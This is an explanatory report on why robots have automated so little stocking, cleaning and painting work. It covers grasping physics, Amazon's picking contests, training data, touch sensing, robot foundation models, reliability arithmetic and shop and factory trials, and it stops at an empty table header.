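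Even in these shops, the robot replaces only a small part of anyone's job. According to the announcement about Harmons, staff typically spend up to 30 hours a week checking for missing items by hand. At the median US stocker's pay, 30 hours a week comes to about $28,000 a year before payroll taxes and benefits. B&R's marketing director said the robot would free staff to serve customers and keep shelves stocked, so the company still expects people to do the stocking. Robots that put goods on shelves exist, but they are much harder to make reliable.

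Shelf scanning therefore supports part of Brain's argument. Robots could scan the shelves, and shops bought them. But no chain had a Tally in every store until six years after its launch, and eleven years after the launch new customers were still starting with a few shops. Fortune's 2024 article quoted the view that the market "is still forming", since many retailers hadn't considered using robots for their shelves. Brain had expected the first big retailer with robots to force its rivals to copy it. In this case the biggest user gave up and smaller chains carried on, so competition has not yet forced retailers either to adopt the robots or to abandon them.

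### Floor-cleaning machines

Walmart kept using robot floor scrubbers after it dropped its shelf-scanning robots. Its earlier plan had called for floor-cleaning robots in 1,500 stores, about five times the minimum number it gave for shelf scanning.

Retailers had not expected this. In the RetailWire survey, 59 percent named shelf scanning as a job that robots could do most effectively, and only 21 percent named floor cleaning. RetailWire ran the survey with Brain Corp, which makes software for robot floor scrubbers (and has no connection with Marshall Brain), so the result did not favor its partner's product.

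A scrubber wets the floor, brushes it and sucks up the dirty water. Cleaners have long pushed or ridden such machines in shops, airports and warehouses. The robot version drives itself, typically along a route that a person has taught it, and stops for or steers around anything in the way. Scrubbing suits a robot well because the floor is flat and always in the same place, the robot presses on it in the same way all night, and someone can easily go over a missed patch again.

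The robot also needs little of the vision that Brain was waiting for. It has to locate itself and detect whether the floor ahead is clear, but it doesn't have to tell a shopping trolley from a cardboard display. Home robots can work with even less. The Roomba, the most familiar cleaning robot, went on sale in 2002, a year before Brain's essays and ten years before neural networks took over image recognition. The early models had no camera and found walls and furniture mostly by bumping into them.

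Home robot vacuums are weak evidence about paid work, because they mostly save time for people who would otherwise vacuum their own floors. When they do replace a paid house cleaner, the change usually wouldn't show up in the government survey, which leaves out workers whom households employ directly.

Floors are also only part of a cleaner's job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* lists cleaning floors, shampooing rugs, washing walls and glass, and removing rubbish as examples of a janitor's heavy cleaning duties. Janitors may also look after the boiler. A robot scrubber only cleans the floors. For maids and housekeeping cleaners, the May 2003 edition lists making beds, replenishing linens, cleaning rooms and halls, and vacuuming. A robot vacuum does only the last of these, and in a hotel it is most useful in the corridors, away from beds and luggage.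 In 2003, 43 percent of these workers were in hotels and similar places, and many of the rest were in hospitals and nursing homes.

These lists count kinds of task, not hours. In a large supermarket, the floor may take up most of a night cleaner's shift, so a scrubber could save more than a quarter of the work there, though it might save almost none in a small office. A person also has to fill and empty the machine's tanks, wash its brushes and clean the corners it can't reach.

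The effect on employment is still hard to see, as a rough calculation shows. If a scrubber saved eight hours of work every night in each of the 1,500 stores where Walmart planned to use one, which is a generous assumption, the total would equal about 2,100 full-time jobs, or roughly 0.1 percent of US janitors. Ten times as many robots, each saving as much time, would replace only about 1 percent, less than the growth in janitors' jobs since 2015.

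### Painting

The number of construction and maintenance painters in the US fell by 14 percent between 2003 and 2015, a period that included the housing crash. It then rose by 6 percent by 2025, while the number of construction and extraction workers as a whole rose by 17 percent. Wall-painting robots remain rare, so they can't explain much of either change in the number of painters.

Painters already use spray guns, a type of machine that the bureau's 2003 description lists beside brushes and rollers. The same description includes removing old paint and mixing colours, and a painter also has to cover floors and fittings and work around windows and doors. A robot that could only spray a bare wall would leave these other tasks to people.

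### Which parts of each job machines do

The table separates regular paid use from trials and rare uses. An entry in the second column means that some workplaces, though not necessarily most, use machines for that part of the job.

| Job | Machines do this in some workplaces | In trials or rare | People still do this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocking shops | Finding gaps, misplaced goods and wrong prices; sorting deliveries on conveyor belts behind some large stores | Putting goods on shelves | Fetching stock from the back room, opening boxes, filling and straightening shelves, collecting most online orders in shops |
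| Janitorial work | Scrubbing and vacuuming large open floors | Cleaning toilets and washrooms | Glass, walls, rubbish, corners, small or cluttered rooms, minor maintenance |
| Cleaning hotel rooms | Vacuuming some corridors | Cleaning bathrooms | Making beds, changing linen and towels, wiping surfaces, tidying around guests' belongings |
| Painting buildings | Almost nothing, apart from spray guns and other tools that a painter operates | Spraying large plain walls | Preparing surfaces, covering floors and fittings, edges and trim, most walls and ceilings |

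## Why is handling things harder than seeing them?

Machines have taken over some shelf checking and floor scrubbing, neither of which involves picking things up. Handling is harder partly because it allows much smaller errors than moving around does, and partly because it depends on things a camera can't show, such as how slippery an object is.

### Lifting a glass

Suppose a robot is cleaning a hotel bathroom and a guest has left a drinking glass on the shelf above the basin. To wipe the shelf, the robot first has to move the glass, which takes six steps:

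1. Find the glass. The robot has to tell it apart from the bottles and toothbrushes around it and estimate its position. Machines are now good at most of this, though glass still confuses distance sensors.
2. Choose a grip. Software proposes places to take hold, ranks them and rejects any that the arm can't reach without hitting something.
3. Make contact. Both fingers should touch the glass at about the same time, because a finger that arrives early pushes the glass along the shelf.
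4. Control the force. The fingers must press hard enough to hold the glass without breaking it.
5. Notice slipping. If the glass starts to slide, the fingers must tighten before it falls.
6. Recover. If the grip fails, the robot has to detect this, find the glass again and try another grip.

Friction sets the minimum force in step 4. When two fingers press on opposite sides of a glass with force N each, friction can hold up a weight of at most 2μN, where μ is the coefficient of friction, a measure of how well the two surfaces grip each other. To lift a glass of mass m, the robot needs N ≥ mg / (2μ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the glass weighs 300 grams and μ is 0.5, each finger must press with about 3 newtons. If soap lowers μ to 0.1, each finger must press with about 15 newtons, which might crack a thin glass. A picture gives only a rough idea of μ, so the robot has to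 correct its grip after touching the glass.

People tighten their grip on a slipping object without thinking. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks describes nerve endings in the fingers, called Meissner corpuscles, that detect the tiny vibrations of an object beginning to slip. Few robots have comparable sensors.

Wiping the shelf is harder in one way, because contact continues for the whole task. *Why household robot servants are a lot harder to build* (Hereid, 2022) gives the example of washing a pan. A person holds and moves the pan with one hand, scrubs with the other and checks that all the food and soap are gone. Hereid writes that physical contact is often difficult to model and even harder to control.

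The research institute Epoch AI also uses a glass to explain why robots are much better at getting around than at handling things. A robot that crosses a bathroom 10 cm too far to the left still gets to the basin, and it can correct its course on the way. Most drinking glasses are narrower than 10 cm, so if the robot makes the same error when it reaches for one, the gripper misses the glass or knocks it over. The margin for error shrinks further once the robot is holding the glass. The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) notes in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* that an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it.

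### Moravec's paradox

Things people find easy can be very hard for machines, and the reverse. This is known as Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. He wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that it was hard, perhaps impossible, to make them perceive things and move around as well as a one-year-old (quoted in Lepora, *Tactile Robotics*, 2025).

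Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had reached a similar view by trying to build a robot that could stack children's blocks. He and his colleague Seymour Papert gave it a mechanical hand, a television camera and a computer, then had to keep adding programs to deal with new complications. Minsky concluded that many everyday problems were much more complicated than the puzzles adults consider hard. By the early 1970s his group was working with simulated blocks instead.

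The paradox helps explain why forecasters went wrong. People judge how hard a task is by how much effort it takes them, and picking up a glass takes almost none. Brain's assumption that capable robot hands would be easy to make fits this pattern.

Moravec's paradox doesn't explain why handling is hard, and it doesn't reliably predict which skills that are easy for people will stay hard for machines. Moravec's own examples were perception and mobility, and machines have since improved enormously at both, while handling has lagged behind. The usual explanation of the paradox is plausible but can't account for this difference. The explanation is that evolution refined such skills over hundreds of millions of years, so people no longer notice the work involved, and that applies equally to seeing, walking and handling.

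### Amazon's picking contests, 2015 to 2017

Amazon held three contests in which university teams built robots to take products from storage or put them away. The contests are now mainly of historical interest, but they took place just as neural networks were transforming machine vision, so they give some idea of which problems remained once robots could see better.

| Contest | Task | Winner | Result | Winner's speed (people: about 400 items an hour) |
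|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Pick 12 named items from a shelf in 20 minutes | RBO, Technical University of Berlin | 10 right, 1 wrong; 148 of 190 points | About 30 an hour |
| 2016 | Put 12 items on a shelf; separately, pick 12 from a shelf | Team Delft, Netherlands | 11 of 12 put away, 9 of 12 picked | About 100 an hour |
| 2017 final | Put away 16 items, then pick an order from storage | Cartman, Australian Centre for Robotic Vision | 14 of 16 put away, then all 9 available items picked; 272 points | About 120 an hour |

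*Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) describes the contest and reports a survey of the teams. The 25 products included biscuits, paperbacks and a wire-mesh pencil cup. The 26 teams together picked only 36 correct items, and about half scored nothing. The winning robot got about 16 percent of its picks wrong. One team's vacuum hose wound around its robot's arm, and another team taped an umbrella to its robot to block the overhead lights. A rubber duck sometimes came in a plastic bag, which made a big difference to the vision software.

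When the 2015 teams ranked six sources of difficulty, perception came out slightly ahead of grasping, with average scores of 4.52 and 4.36 (higher means harder). This seems to be only weak support for Brain's view that vision was the main obstacle, because two-thirds of the teams identified objects partly by simple colour statistics, a method that was soon out of date. Eight of the 13 teams that scored points also avoided the hardest part of grasping by using suction, which needs one good patch of surface instead of fingers placed carefully on opposite sides.

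A year later, Team Delft used neural networks to recognise the products, which worked very well even when the lighting changed. *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016) traces most of the robot's difficulties to planning a path for the arm. The software treated contact with anything except the target as a collision, so it rejected many possible grips in crowded bins. The team's main lesson was that handling things requires contact with whatever is around them, and that a reliable robot would need to sense force and have a gripper with some give.

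*Cartman* (Morrison, Tow and colleagues, 2017) reports a 7.2-hour test on 17 objects, run after the robot won the 2017 Amazon Robotics Challenge. The robot made 863 grasp attempts, and 622 (72 percent) succeeded. In 168 of the failed attempts, it never got hold of the object. Faulty vision caused 27.6 percent of those 168 failures. In 54.6 percent, the robot had identified an object within its reach but couldn't grip it. In the rest, something was in the way or the gripper couldn't get to the object.

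These figures suggest that grasping became the bigger problem as vision improved, but they don't measure a trend. The 2015 ranking is based on opinions, the 2017 count comes from one robot, and one pair of small, flat scissors caused 40 percent of that robot's failed grasps.

Cartman's success also depended on recovery, the last step in the list above. The robot stored three good suction points for each object and tried the next if one failed. Scales under the boxes let it check whether it was holding the right object or had dropped it. Only 10 of its 241 failures needed a person to intervene.

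Amazon later used robot arms at scale, though for sealed packages instead of loose products. Six years after the last contest, *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (2023), from Amazon Robotics, described picking from cluttered piles as only recently robust enough for this. By then the company's Robin robots had handled more than 2 billion packages, according to *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023). The robots choose grips using software that predicts from past picks which one is most likely to work. Amazon later cut failures by a further 20 percent in a test of over 2 million picks, according to *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2025).

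### Too little data

One proposed reason handling is harder is that robots have far less training data than language and vision models do. Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Robots need video paired with the motor commands that produced the movement, and in August 2025 the largest dataset made by people steering robots through tasks contained about one year of data.

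There are other ways to get data, but each has a weakness. Simulation works well for flying, walking and even backflips, but badly for handling, where tiny errors in modeling friction or the shape of a soft object change the outcome. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people cooking or folding laundry, but software can't reliably recover exact finger movements from flat images. Robots already at work also produce data, though mostly about one narrow task. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of robot data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. None of it shows a robot how to wipe a shelf, so varied data is still scarce.

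Companies have since found a faster way to gather data, by recording people at work. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) cites press reports of collections of 270,000 to more than 500,000 hours, recorded with wearable devices. Figure, a California company that makes humanoid robots, plans to spend a billion dollars over a year paying people to film themselves doing chores, according to *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026). Counted round the clock, 500,000 hours is about 57 years, which is less than a thousandth of Goldberg's 100,000 years but far more than the one year he started from.

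An hour of human data is less useful for training a robot than an hour of robot data, because a person's hand differs from a robot's and a recording may leave out the forces the hand applied. Pei describes one study in which 10,000 hours of recordings from gloves trained a robot better than 2 million hours of web video. In another, adding too much human data relative to robot data made the results worse.

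### Weak touch

Another proposed cause is that robots have little sense of touch. According to Brooks, the hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. He describes an experiment by the Swedish researcher Roland Johansson in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she dropped matches and took four times as long. She eventually succeeded, so the experiment shows that this kind of task is much harder without touch but still possible.

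Remote-controlled arms provide similar evidence. From the late 1940s, engineers built pairs of mechanical arms for handling radioactive material. An operator moved one arm, and the other copied it through metal tapes that also carried the forces back to the operator's hand. Lepora mentions a 1950s film in which such an arm puts a cigarette in a secretary's mouth, strikes a match and lights the cigarette. The arms ended in simple pinch grippers, but the operator's control and ability to feel the forces made up for the crude hand.

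Engineers have long known that vision is not enough for handling objects. Lepora quotes the engineer Antal Bejczy as saying that the key events in handling "are not contained in visual data". A 1982 review lists most of the basic kinds of touch sensor still in use. But publications on robot touch declined between about 1995 and 2009, and a 2008 review includes a joke that touch sensing always seems to be a few years from widespread use. Only one of the teams surveyed after the 2015 Amazon contest had fitted its gripper with a touch sensor.

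### Fragile and costly hands

Robot hands are the remaining possible explanation. Most robots still grip with suction cups or with two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. Brooks argues that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work.

The cost of robot hands is a much weaker explanation than it was. The Shadow Dexterous Hand, long a standard research model, costs more than $100,000. Pei lists a hand with 22 independently driven joints at about $6,500, a simpler hand with six at under $1,000, and open-source designs at a few hundred dollars. Market trackers in China expect shipments to grow from about 19,000 hands in 2025 to 70,000 in 2026.

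Durability is less certain. One open-source hand ran for 10,000 cycles without failing, and the maker of another claims more than 300,000 grasps. At 400 grasps an hour, the speed of human pickers in Amazon's warehouses, that is equivalent to 25 hours of work for the first hand and 750 hours, or about 19 working weeks, for the second.

Many useful tasks may not need human-like hands. In the 2015 survey, 15 of the 25 teams thought such hands were not essential for the wide use of autonomous robots, and the old remote-controlled arms are some evidence for that view.

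### How a robot foundation model learns

The main attempt to overcome these obstacles is the robot foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to control robots. Developers usually start with a model that already handles text and images. The US start-up Physical Intelligence built π0.7 on Google's Gemma 3, which has 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and added an 860-million-parameter network to produce movements, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

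The developers then train the model on recordings of robots doing tasks, mostly while a person steers them remotely (teleoperation). Each recording combines camera images, an instruction such as "put the glass in the sink" and the robot's movements. The model learns to produce the next short burst of movement from the images and the instruction. The robot carries it out, takes new images and repeats the process.

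Many of these models learn movements by a method called flow matching. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MV-WAM*, set out the standard version. Take a recorded movement a₀ and some random noise a₁, and mix them:

a_τ = (1 − τ)a₀ + τa₁

Here τ is a number between 0 (all movement) and 1 (all noise). The network is given the mixture and learns to predict a₁ − a₀, the direction from the movement to the noise. To move the robot, the software starts with pure noise and follows the predicted direction backwards in small steps until it has a usable movement. This suits handling because there are often several good ways to grip an object. A network that averaged a grip from the left and one from the right might send the gripper to the middle and miss, but starting from random noise tends to produce one grip or the other.

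Some developers add video of people, which contains no robot commands. Finally, developers usually fine-tune the model, training it further on examples of the task it will do. Epoch AI describes a Toyota Research Institute comparison covering 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated attempts. In it, a fine-tuned general model matched or beat models trained for a single task on nearly every task.

### What the newest models can do in unfamiliar places

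A hotel would need robots capable of transfer, meaning success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data, because every guest leaves a different mess. The results below come from different tests, so they don't form a ranking.

| Date | Model | What was new to the robot | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | π0.5 (Physical Intelligence) | Homes | 50 to 80% on household tasks |
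| April 2026 | π0.7 (Physical Intelligence) | Folding shirts with arms that had no folding data of their own | 80% |
| June 2026 | MV-WAM (Peking University and others) | Lighting, backgrounds and layouts, in simulation | 55.7% across 50 tasks |
| September 2026 | Helix 2.5 (Figure) | 30 homes | 56% on making beds, folding towels and tidying |

The π0.5 figures come from TBPN Digest's *Physical Intelligence's PI05 robot can clean a home it has never seen* (2025), a summary of an interview with two of Physical Intelligence's founders. The company's *π0.7* (2026) described a model that could combine skills from different tasks, for example to use a kitchen appliance it had never encountered. In one test, the robot's success rate on an air fryer task rose from 5 to 95 percent after a researcher spent about half an hour rewording its instructions, BusinessGhana reported.

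Figure's Helix 2.5 model provides the clearest evidence that more data helps. Figure tested it in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the company had collected no training data. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56 percent), according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), and the scorers didn't know which model they were judging. A version with the same robot and task data, but without the large collection of human recordings, succeeded in 9 percent. Figure counted only complete tasks as successes, according to Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026).

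The robots had still trained on bed-making, towels and tidying elsewhere, so only the homes and the objects in them were new. They were also slow, taking more than five minutes to fold four towels in one video, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). In another video, a robot failed to pick something up and tried again from a different angle without help, the kind of recovery that won the 2017 contest.

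Chen and colleagues found that tests in familiar settings can miss a model's weaknesses. They tested existing models that learn to predict video and movements together. When the lighting, background and objects changed, these models' success rates fell by about 54 percentage points, compared with 21 to 30 points for simpler models. The team's own design did much better and averaged 77.5 percent on four tasks with a real two-armed robot.

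For commercial work, companies still adapt the models to each job. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service in October that lets customers upload their own data to fine-tune the company's latest models.

### Will more data be enough?

According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, six leading roboticists debated whether "data will solve robotics and automation" at a conference in Atlanta in May 2025. Those who say yes point to speech recognition, image labelling and language, where general learning methods with enough data and computing power overtook systems that experts had designed by hand. The builders of robot foundation models expect the same in robotics. A Physical Intelligence customer wrote that these models improve with more data instead of more engineering hours, and that each new version had worked noticeably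 better on its robots.

Brooks accepts that learning won in those fields but thinks the comparison fails for touch. In each case, he argues, engineers first put the data into a form that kept what mattered. Speech software splits sound into frequency bands, image networks keep neighbouring pixels together, and language models break text into common pieces. These methods built on existing ways of recording and sending speech, pictures and writing. Nobody has a comparable way to record and replay touch, so Brooks thinks companies that train robots on video are collecting the wrong data. In September 2025 he predicted that the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune in February that he was still calling the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking".

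Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson turned the doubts into a challenge of 15 tasks that any eight-year-old can do, such as cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand. Physical Intelligence responded in December 2025 by fine-tuning its latest model on several of these tasks. Epoch AI puts the average success rate at about 52 percent, and most of the tasks needed less than nine hours of new data. One robot unlocked a door with a key, which Holson called a "crazy hard precision skill", especially without any force sensing. The result counts against the strongest version of Brooks's argument, that robots can't learn such skills without touch. It is weaker evidence against his complaint that robots don't generalise well beyond the tasks they master, because the company didn't show the robot opening other locks.

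That complaint applies less to Helix 2.5, which worked in 30 unfamiliar homes. But its tasks were among those that depend least on touch. Holson had already pointed out that a robot can fold towels by pinching and pulling, can see whether it has hold of the cloth, and can still succeed if it is off by a centimetre or more. Handling a wet glass or scrubbing a tap leaves less room for error.

Goldberg disagrees with the optimists mainly about timing. He expects learning from data to produce general-purpose robots eventually, but thinks it will take too long for investors. He would put robots to work now on narrower jobs, using conventional engineering alongside learning, and let them collect data as they go. Ambi's sorting machines work this way, with people helping remotely when a machine drops a package. The builders' best reply is that his 100,000-year estimate assumed slower data collection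 than companies already achieve. Goldberg answers that recordings of people are too imprecise to replace robot data, and the study in which glove recordings worked better than web video partly supports him. Goldberg, Brooks and the model builders all have companies that would benefit if their own views proved right.

It is also unclear how fast more data will help. Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation*, find that robot learning has not yet shown the reliable link between scale and performance seen in language and vision. Pei cites a newer study in which a model's errors fell steadily with the logarithm of the hours of human recordings. If that pattern holds, each tenfold increase in hours reduces errors by the same amount, so even a billion dollars' worth of recordings might buy only a few such reductions.

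The most useful test would be to have a robot do tasks that depend on force and touch, such as scrubbing and handling wet glassware, in many bathrooms it had never seen. Pei's survey, which covers work up to early November 2026, found only limited evidence that skills involving a lot of contact carry over to a differently shaped hand without retraining, or that robots with such hands can work reliably for long periods.

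## How reliable does a robot have to be?

Figure's robots completed 56 percent of their chores in homes they had never seen. That is a strong research result, but no hotel could use a robot that leaves almost half its jobs unfinished. How much better a robot has to be depends on how much work it does, how much its failures cost and who fixes them.

Reliability can mean the share of attempts that succeed without human help (the success rate) or the working time between failures. The same robot can look good on one measure and bad on the other. At a 98 percent success rate, a robot that handles 125 items an hour fails every 24 minutes on average, while one that handles ten an hour fails every five hours.

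### How small error rates add up

In some jobs, one failed step spoils the result. If such a job has n steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole job succeeds with probability pⁿ. Suppose cleaning a bathroom takes 50 steps. A robot that gets each step right 98 percent of the time finishes the bathroom only 36 percent of the time, because 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36. At 99.9 percent per step, it finishes about 95 percent of the time.

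A robot stocking shelves can tolerate more failures, since a dropped can doesn't spoil the next one. If it places 1,000 items in a shift, it fails about 20 times at 98 percent reliability and about once at 99.9 percent. But to place each item, the robot has to find it, reach it, grip it, carry it and put it down. To get 98 percent of items right, it needs to succeed about 99.6 percent of the time at each of those five steps.

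A robot is much more likely to finish a job if it can recover from its failures. Suppose it notices a share d of its failed steps and retries each of those once, with the same chance of success, p. Each step then succeeds with probability p + (1 − p)dp. The table shows the results for the 50-step bathroom when p is 98 percent.

| Share of failures the robot notices and retries | Success per step | Chance of finishing all 50 steps |
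|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 36% |
| Half | 99.0% | 60% |
| Nine in ten | 99.8% | 89% |
| All | 99.96% | 98% |

So a clumsy robot that always detects its mistakes can be more reliable than a more skilful one that doesn't. The formula overestimates reliability, though, because it treats the second attempt as independent of the first. A robot that confuses one brand of soup with another will probably do so again, and it can't retry with a jar it has just broken.

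An average success rate also counts all failures equally, even though some take longer to put right than others. If a robot fails on 20 of the 1,000 items it handles in a shift, each time leaving a can on the trolley that a clerk shelves in 30 seconds, its failures take up ten minutes of staff time. If a second robot fails only once in 1,000 items but knocks down a row of bottles that takes half an hour to clean up, it takes up three times as much staff time despite its far better success rate.

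Rare failures are hard to measure as well as costly. If a robot fails at a rate of f, its chance of completing n attempts without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when n is about 3/f. A hundred perfect attempts in a row therefore rule out only failure rates above about 3 percent. Supporting a claim of 99.9 percent reliability takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure. Ruling out an accident rate of one in 100,000 items would take 300,000 attempts without an accident, or 300 shifts of 1,000 items each. Few published robot tests include nearly that many attempts.

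### A stocking robot in a mock supermarket

Robots have been able to put goods on a shelf for at least ten years. *Knowledge-Enabled Robotic Agents for Shelf Replenishment in Cluttered Retail Environments* (Winkler, Bálint-Benczédi and colleagues, 2016) describes how a PR2, a two-armed research robot, tidied and restocked a real shop rack. Measurements over hundreds of items came later. *From Pixels to Shelf* (Peron, Fernandez-Ayala and Segelmark, 2025) reports one of the most useful sets, because it compares the robot with human workers and includes a result unfavorable to the robot.

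The team used a Stretch 3, a commercial robot with a wheeled base, a vertical lift, a telescopic arm and a simple gripper, which they priced at $25,000. A separate computer with a powerful graphics card handled the heavier vision work over Wi-Fi. They built a mock supermarket in a laboratory and copied overnight stocking conditions, with the store closed to customers, the lights on and the goods on a trolley near the shelves.

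The robot's laser distance sensor can't measure distances under 20 centimetres, but the robot has to work about 10 centimetres from the shelf. So the team slid small printed markers, 35 millimetres wide, into the holders for price labels. The robot's camera read the markers, and the software calculated the robot's position from them. Each marker takes seconds to fit, so this is an easy way to make a shop a little more like a structured environment.

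To stock an item, the robot photographed the trolley, and its software outlined each object and identified the right product. The robot adjusted its position until its gripper lined up with the product, then picked it up. It looked up the product's place in the shop's shelf plan, found the nearest marker and chose a free spot near the front edge. It lowered the item until sensors in the arm detected the shelf, then let go.

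In 70 tasks, the robot handled 724 items and placed all but 12 correctly (98.3 percent). With so few failures, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 97 to 99 percent. The robot completed 61 of the 70 tasks in full (87 percent). If failures were independent, the formula pⁿ would predict about 84 percent for tasks of about ten items. The small difference could be chance, though Peron and colleagues noticed that several picks sometimes failed in the same task, perhaps because of network delays.

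Eight of the nine incomplete tasks were only partial failures. In the ninth, the robot lost sight of its marker and a person had to step in.

All the failures to pick up an item came from misidentifying products. This is only weak support for Brain's view that vision is the obstacle, because the team had already removed much of the handling problem by choosing cans and small boxes that suited the gripper. For some products the team had trained a dedicated recognition model, which was 97.5 percent accurate and took 0.2 seconds. For the rest, the robot sent pictures to GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, which was 84.7 percent accurate and took 6.9 seconds. All the picking failures involved products that relied on GPT-4o. That model dates from 2024, so a newer general model would probably do better.

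The robot also needed gaps of 3 centimetres between boxes, while shops usually leave about 3 millimetres. It could place cans about 5 millimetres apart. A supermarket that used it for boxes would lose shelf space, which the success rate doesn't measure.

Speed was a much bigger problem than accuracy. The robot took 68.2 seconds per item on average, and people are about ten times faster. At that speed, it would place about 420 items in an eight-hour shift. Peron and colleagues attribute about 80 percent of the difference to the robot's hardware and 20 percent to its software, so better vision alone would close little of the gap.

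To compare cost as well, they calculated an index for each way of stocking shelves:

index = 1,000 / (annual cost × time per item)

On this index, where higher is better, people scored 2.18, the robot 0.75, and the same robot under a person's remote control 0.24. Assuming it lasts 5,000 hours, the robot cost much less per year than a worker, but its slowness more than cancelled the saving. Remote control was somewhat faster than letting the robot work alone, but it needed both a robot and a full-time operator. The index leaves out errors, and counting the items someone would have to fix in the morning would widen the gap between the robot and a person.

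### Six humanoids in a convenience store

The mock supermarket had no customers, but AGIBOT, a Shanghai company that makes humanoid robots, has tested its robots in a working convenience store in the city. Six of its Genie G2 robots worked there for 24 hours from 10 a.m. on 2 November 2026, each with its own job, and the company streamed the test live. The counts and assessments below come from Gasgoo's *AgiBot's Convenience Store Test* (2026).

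| Job | Tasks in 24 hours | AGIBOT's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting customers | 683 | Passed, with the best customer rating |
| Fetching and delivering goods | 369 | Passed |
| Making coffee | 147 | Passed |
| Serving hot food | 126 | Passed, though it sometimes dropped a corn cob |
| Patrolling and restocking shelves | 277 | Failed: rarely acted unprompted and couldn't keep up with the shop |
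| Clearing tables | 128 | Failed: left its route and went out of the shop |

The two robots that failed had the jobs closest to stocking and cleaning, while the robot that did best had a job in which a mistake does almost no harm. Buyers also seem to prefer robots for jobs in which mistakes do little harm. About 22,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint cited by Gasgoo. More than 60 percent went to entertainment, commercial performances, education and data collection, and about 19 percent to guided tours and greeting shoppers. Manufacturing took 13 percent and logistics 5 percent.

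The total of 1,730 tasks is weak evidence of reliability. Greetings make up two-fifths of it. The 277 restocking tasks include patrols, so they aren't a count of items placed. *机器人便利店24小时营业，在真实场景中学习成长*, a Xinhua report (孙 and 游, 2026), describes them as restocking inspections and attributes the totals to the company. A success rate also can't be calculated from completed tasks without the number of attempts. And a shop robot can make only as many coffees as customers order, so 147 coffees in a day doesn't measure its speed.

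AGIBOT said its measures included the success rate on the first attempt, how often a person took over, and how long recovery took, all of which a shop owner would want to know. According to TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026), reports of the test don't make clear whether the robots needed charging breaks, maintenance or human help, or whether they matched people on speed or cost.

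The test was still harder than an ordinary demonstration. Invited guests asked for sugar-free cola from among nearly identical bottles, mixed up a whole rack of chewing gum and blocked the aisle, according to 紫牛新闻's *会吐槽“工作好难”还会调侃回应刁难，被全网围观的便利店“硅基打工人”咋样了？* (2026). The robots put the gum back one box at a time and drove around the obstacles. One robot used the wrong grip force and dropped a piece of cake, then adjusted its gripper and tried again.

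东方财富网's *机器人便利店24小时“打工” 具身智能求解落地真实场景* (2026), republished from the Securities Times, reports that many robot demonstrations still rely on engineers who stand ready to take over, while AGIBOT's rules required its robots to find and fix problems without adjustments on site. It also describes an earlier trial by a well-known chain, which wanted robots to mind a shop at night. In summer the robots couldn't hold cold glass bottles wet with condensation and kept smashing them, and the project failed.

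Some of AGIBOT's early faults were unrelated to handling. Orders failed to go through, the system didn't update their status, and robots got in each other's way. Ren Guanghui, a vice president at the company's research centre, said two technical hurdles remain: covering rare problems and adapting to a new shop from a few examples. He declined to give a date for wide use, saying it depends on the task.

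### The same robot on a factory line

Five months earlier, AGIBOT had streamed the same model at work in the Nanchang factory of Longcheer, an electronics manufacturer. Several G2 robots took tablet computers off a production line, put them into test cabinets and sorted the good ones from the faulty ones. They did this 17,625 times in six days with a success rate of 99.99 percent, according to 紫牛新闻's *机器人工厂实地打工！智元精灵G2六天全透明直播产线作业成功率99.99%* (2026). The stream covered more than 64 hours of work (何, 2026, *机器人连续6天工厂作业直播，作业成功率达99.99%！*).

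A success rate of 99.99 percent over that many attempts means one or two failures. The sample is large enough to take seriously, even though the company counted the failures itself. The robots had been working on that line since March, after testing and adjustment, and reportedly needed no continuous human help.

The robots' work was much easier in the factory than in the shop. Every tablet was the same shape, the conveyor brought it to the same place, and the test cabinet exchanged signals with the robot. A shopper might put a bottle anywhere. The contrast between the two runs is good evidence that reliability depends on both the robot and its surroundings, so 99.99 percent in a factory gives little idea of how the same machine would do in a shop.

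Dyna Robotics, a California company, reported in 2025 that its DYNA-1 model had folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, with a success rate of 99.4 percent. That is about five badly folded napkins in a day. The robot did only one task at one table, and its mistakes were easy to fix.

| Run | Setting | Attempts | Success rate | Who counted | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
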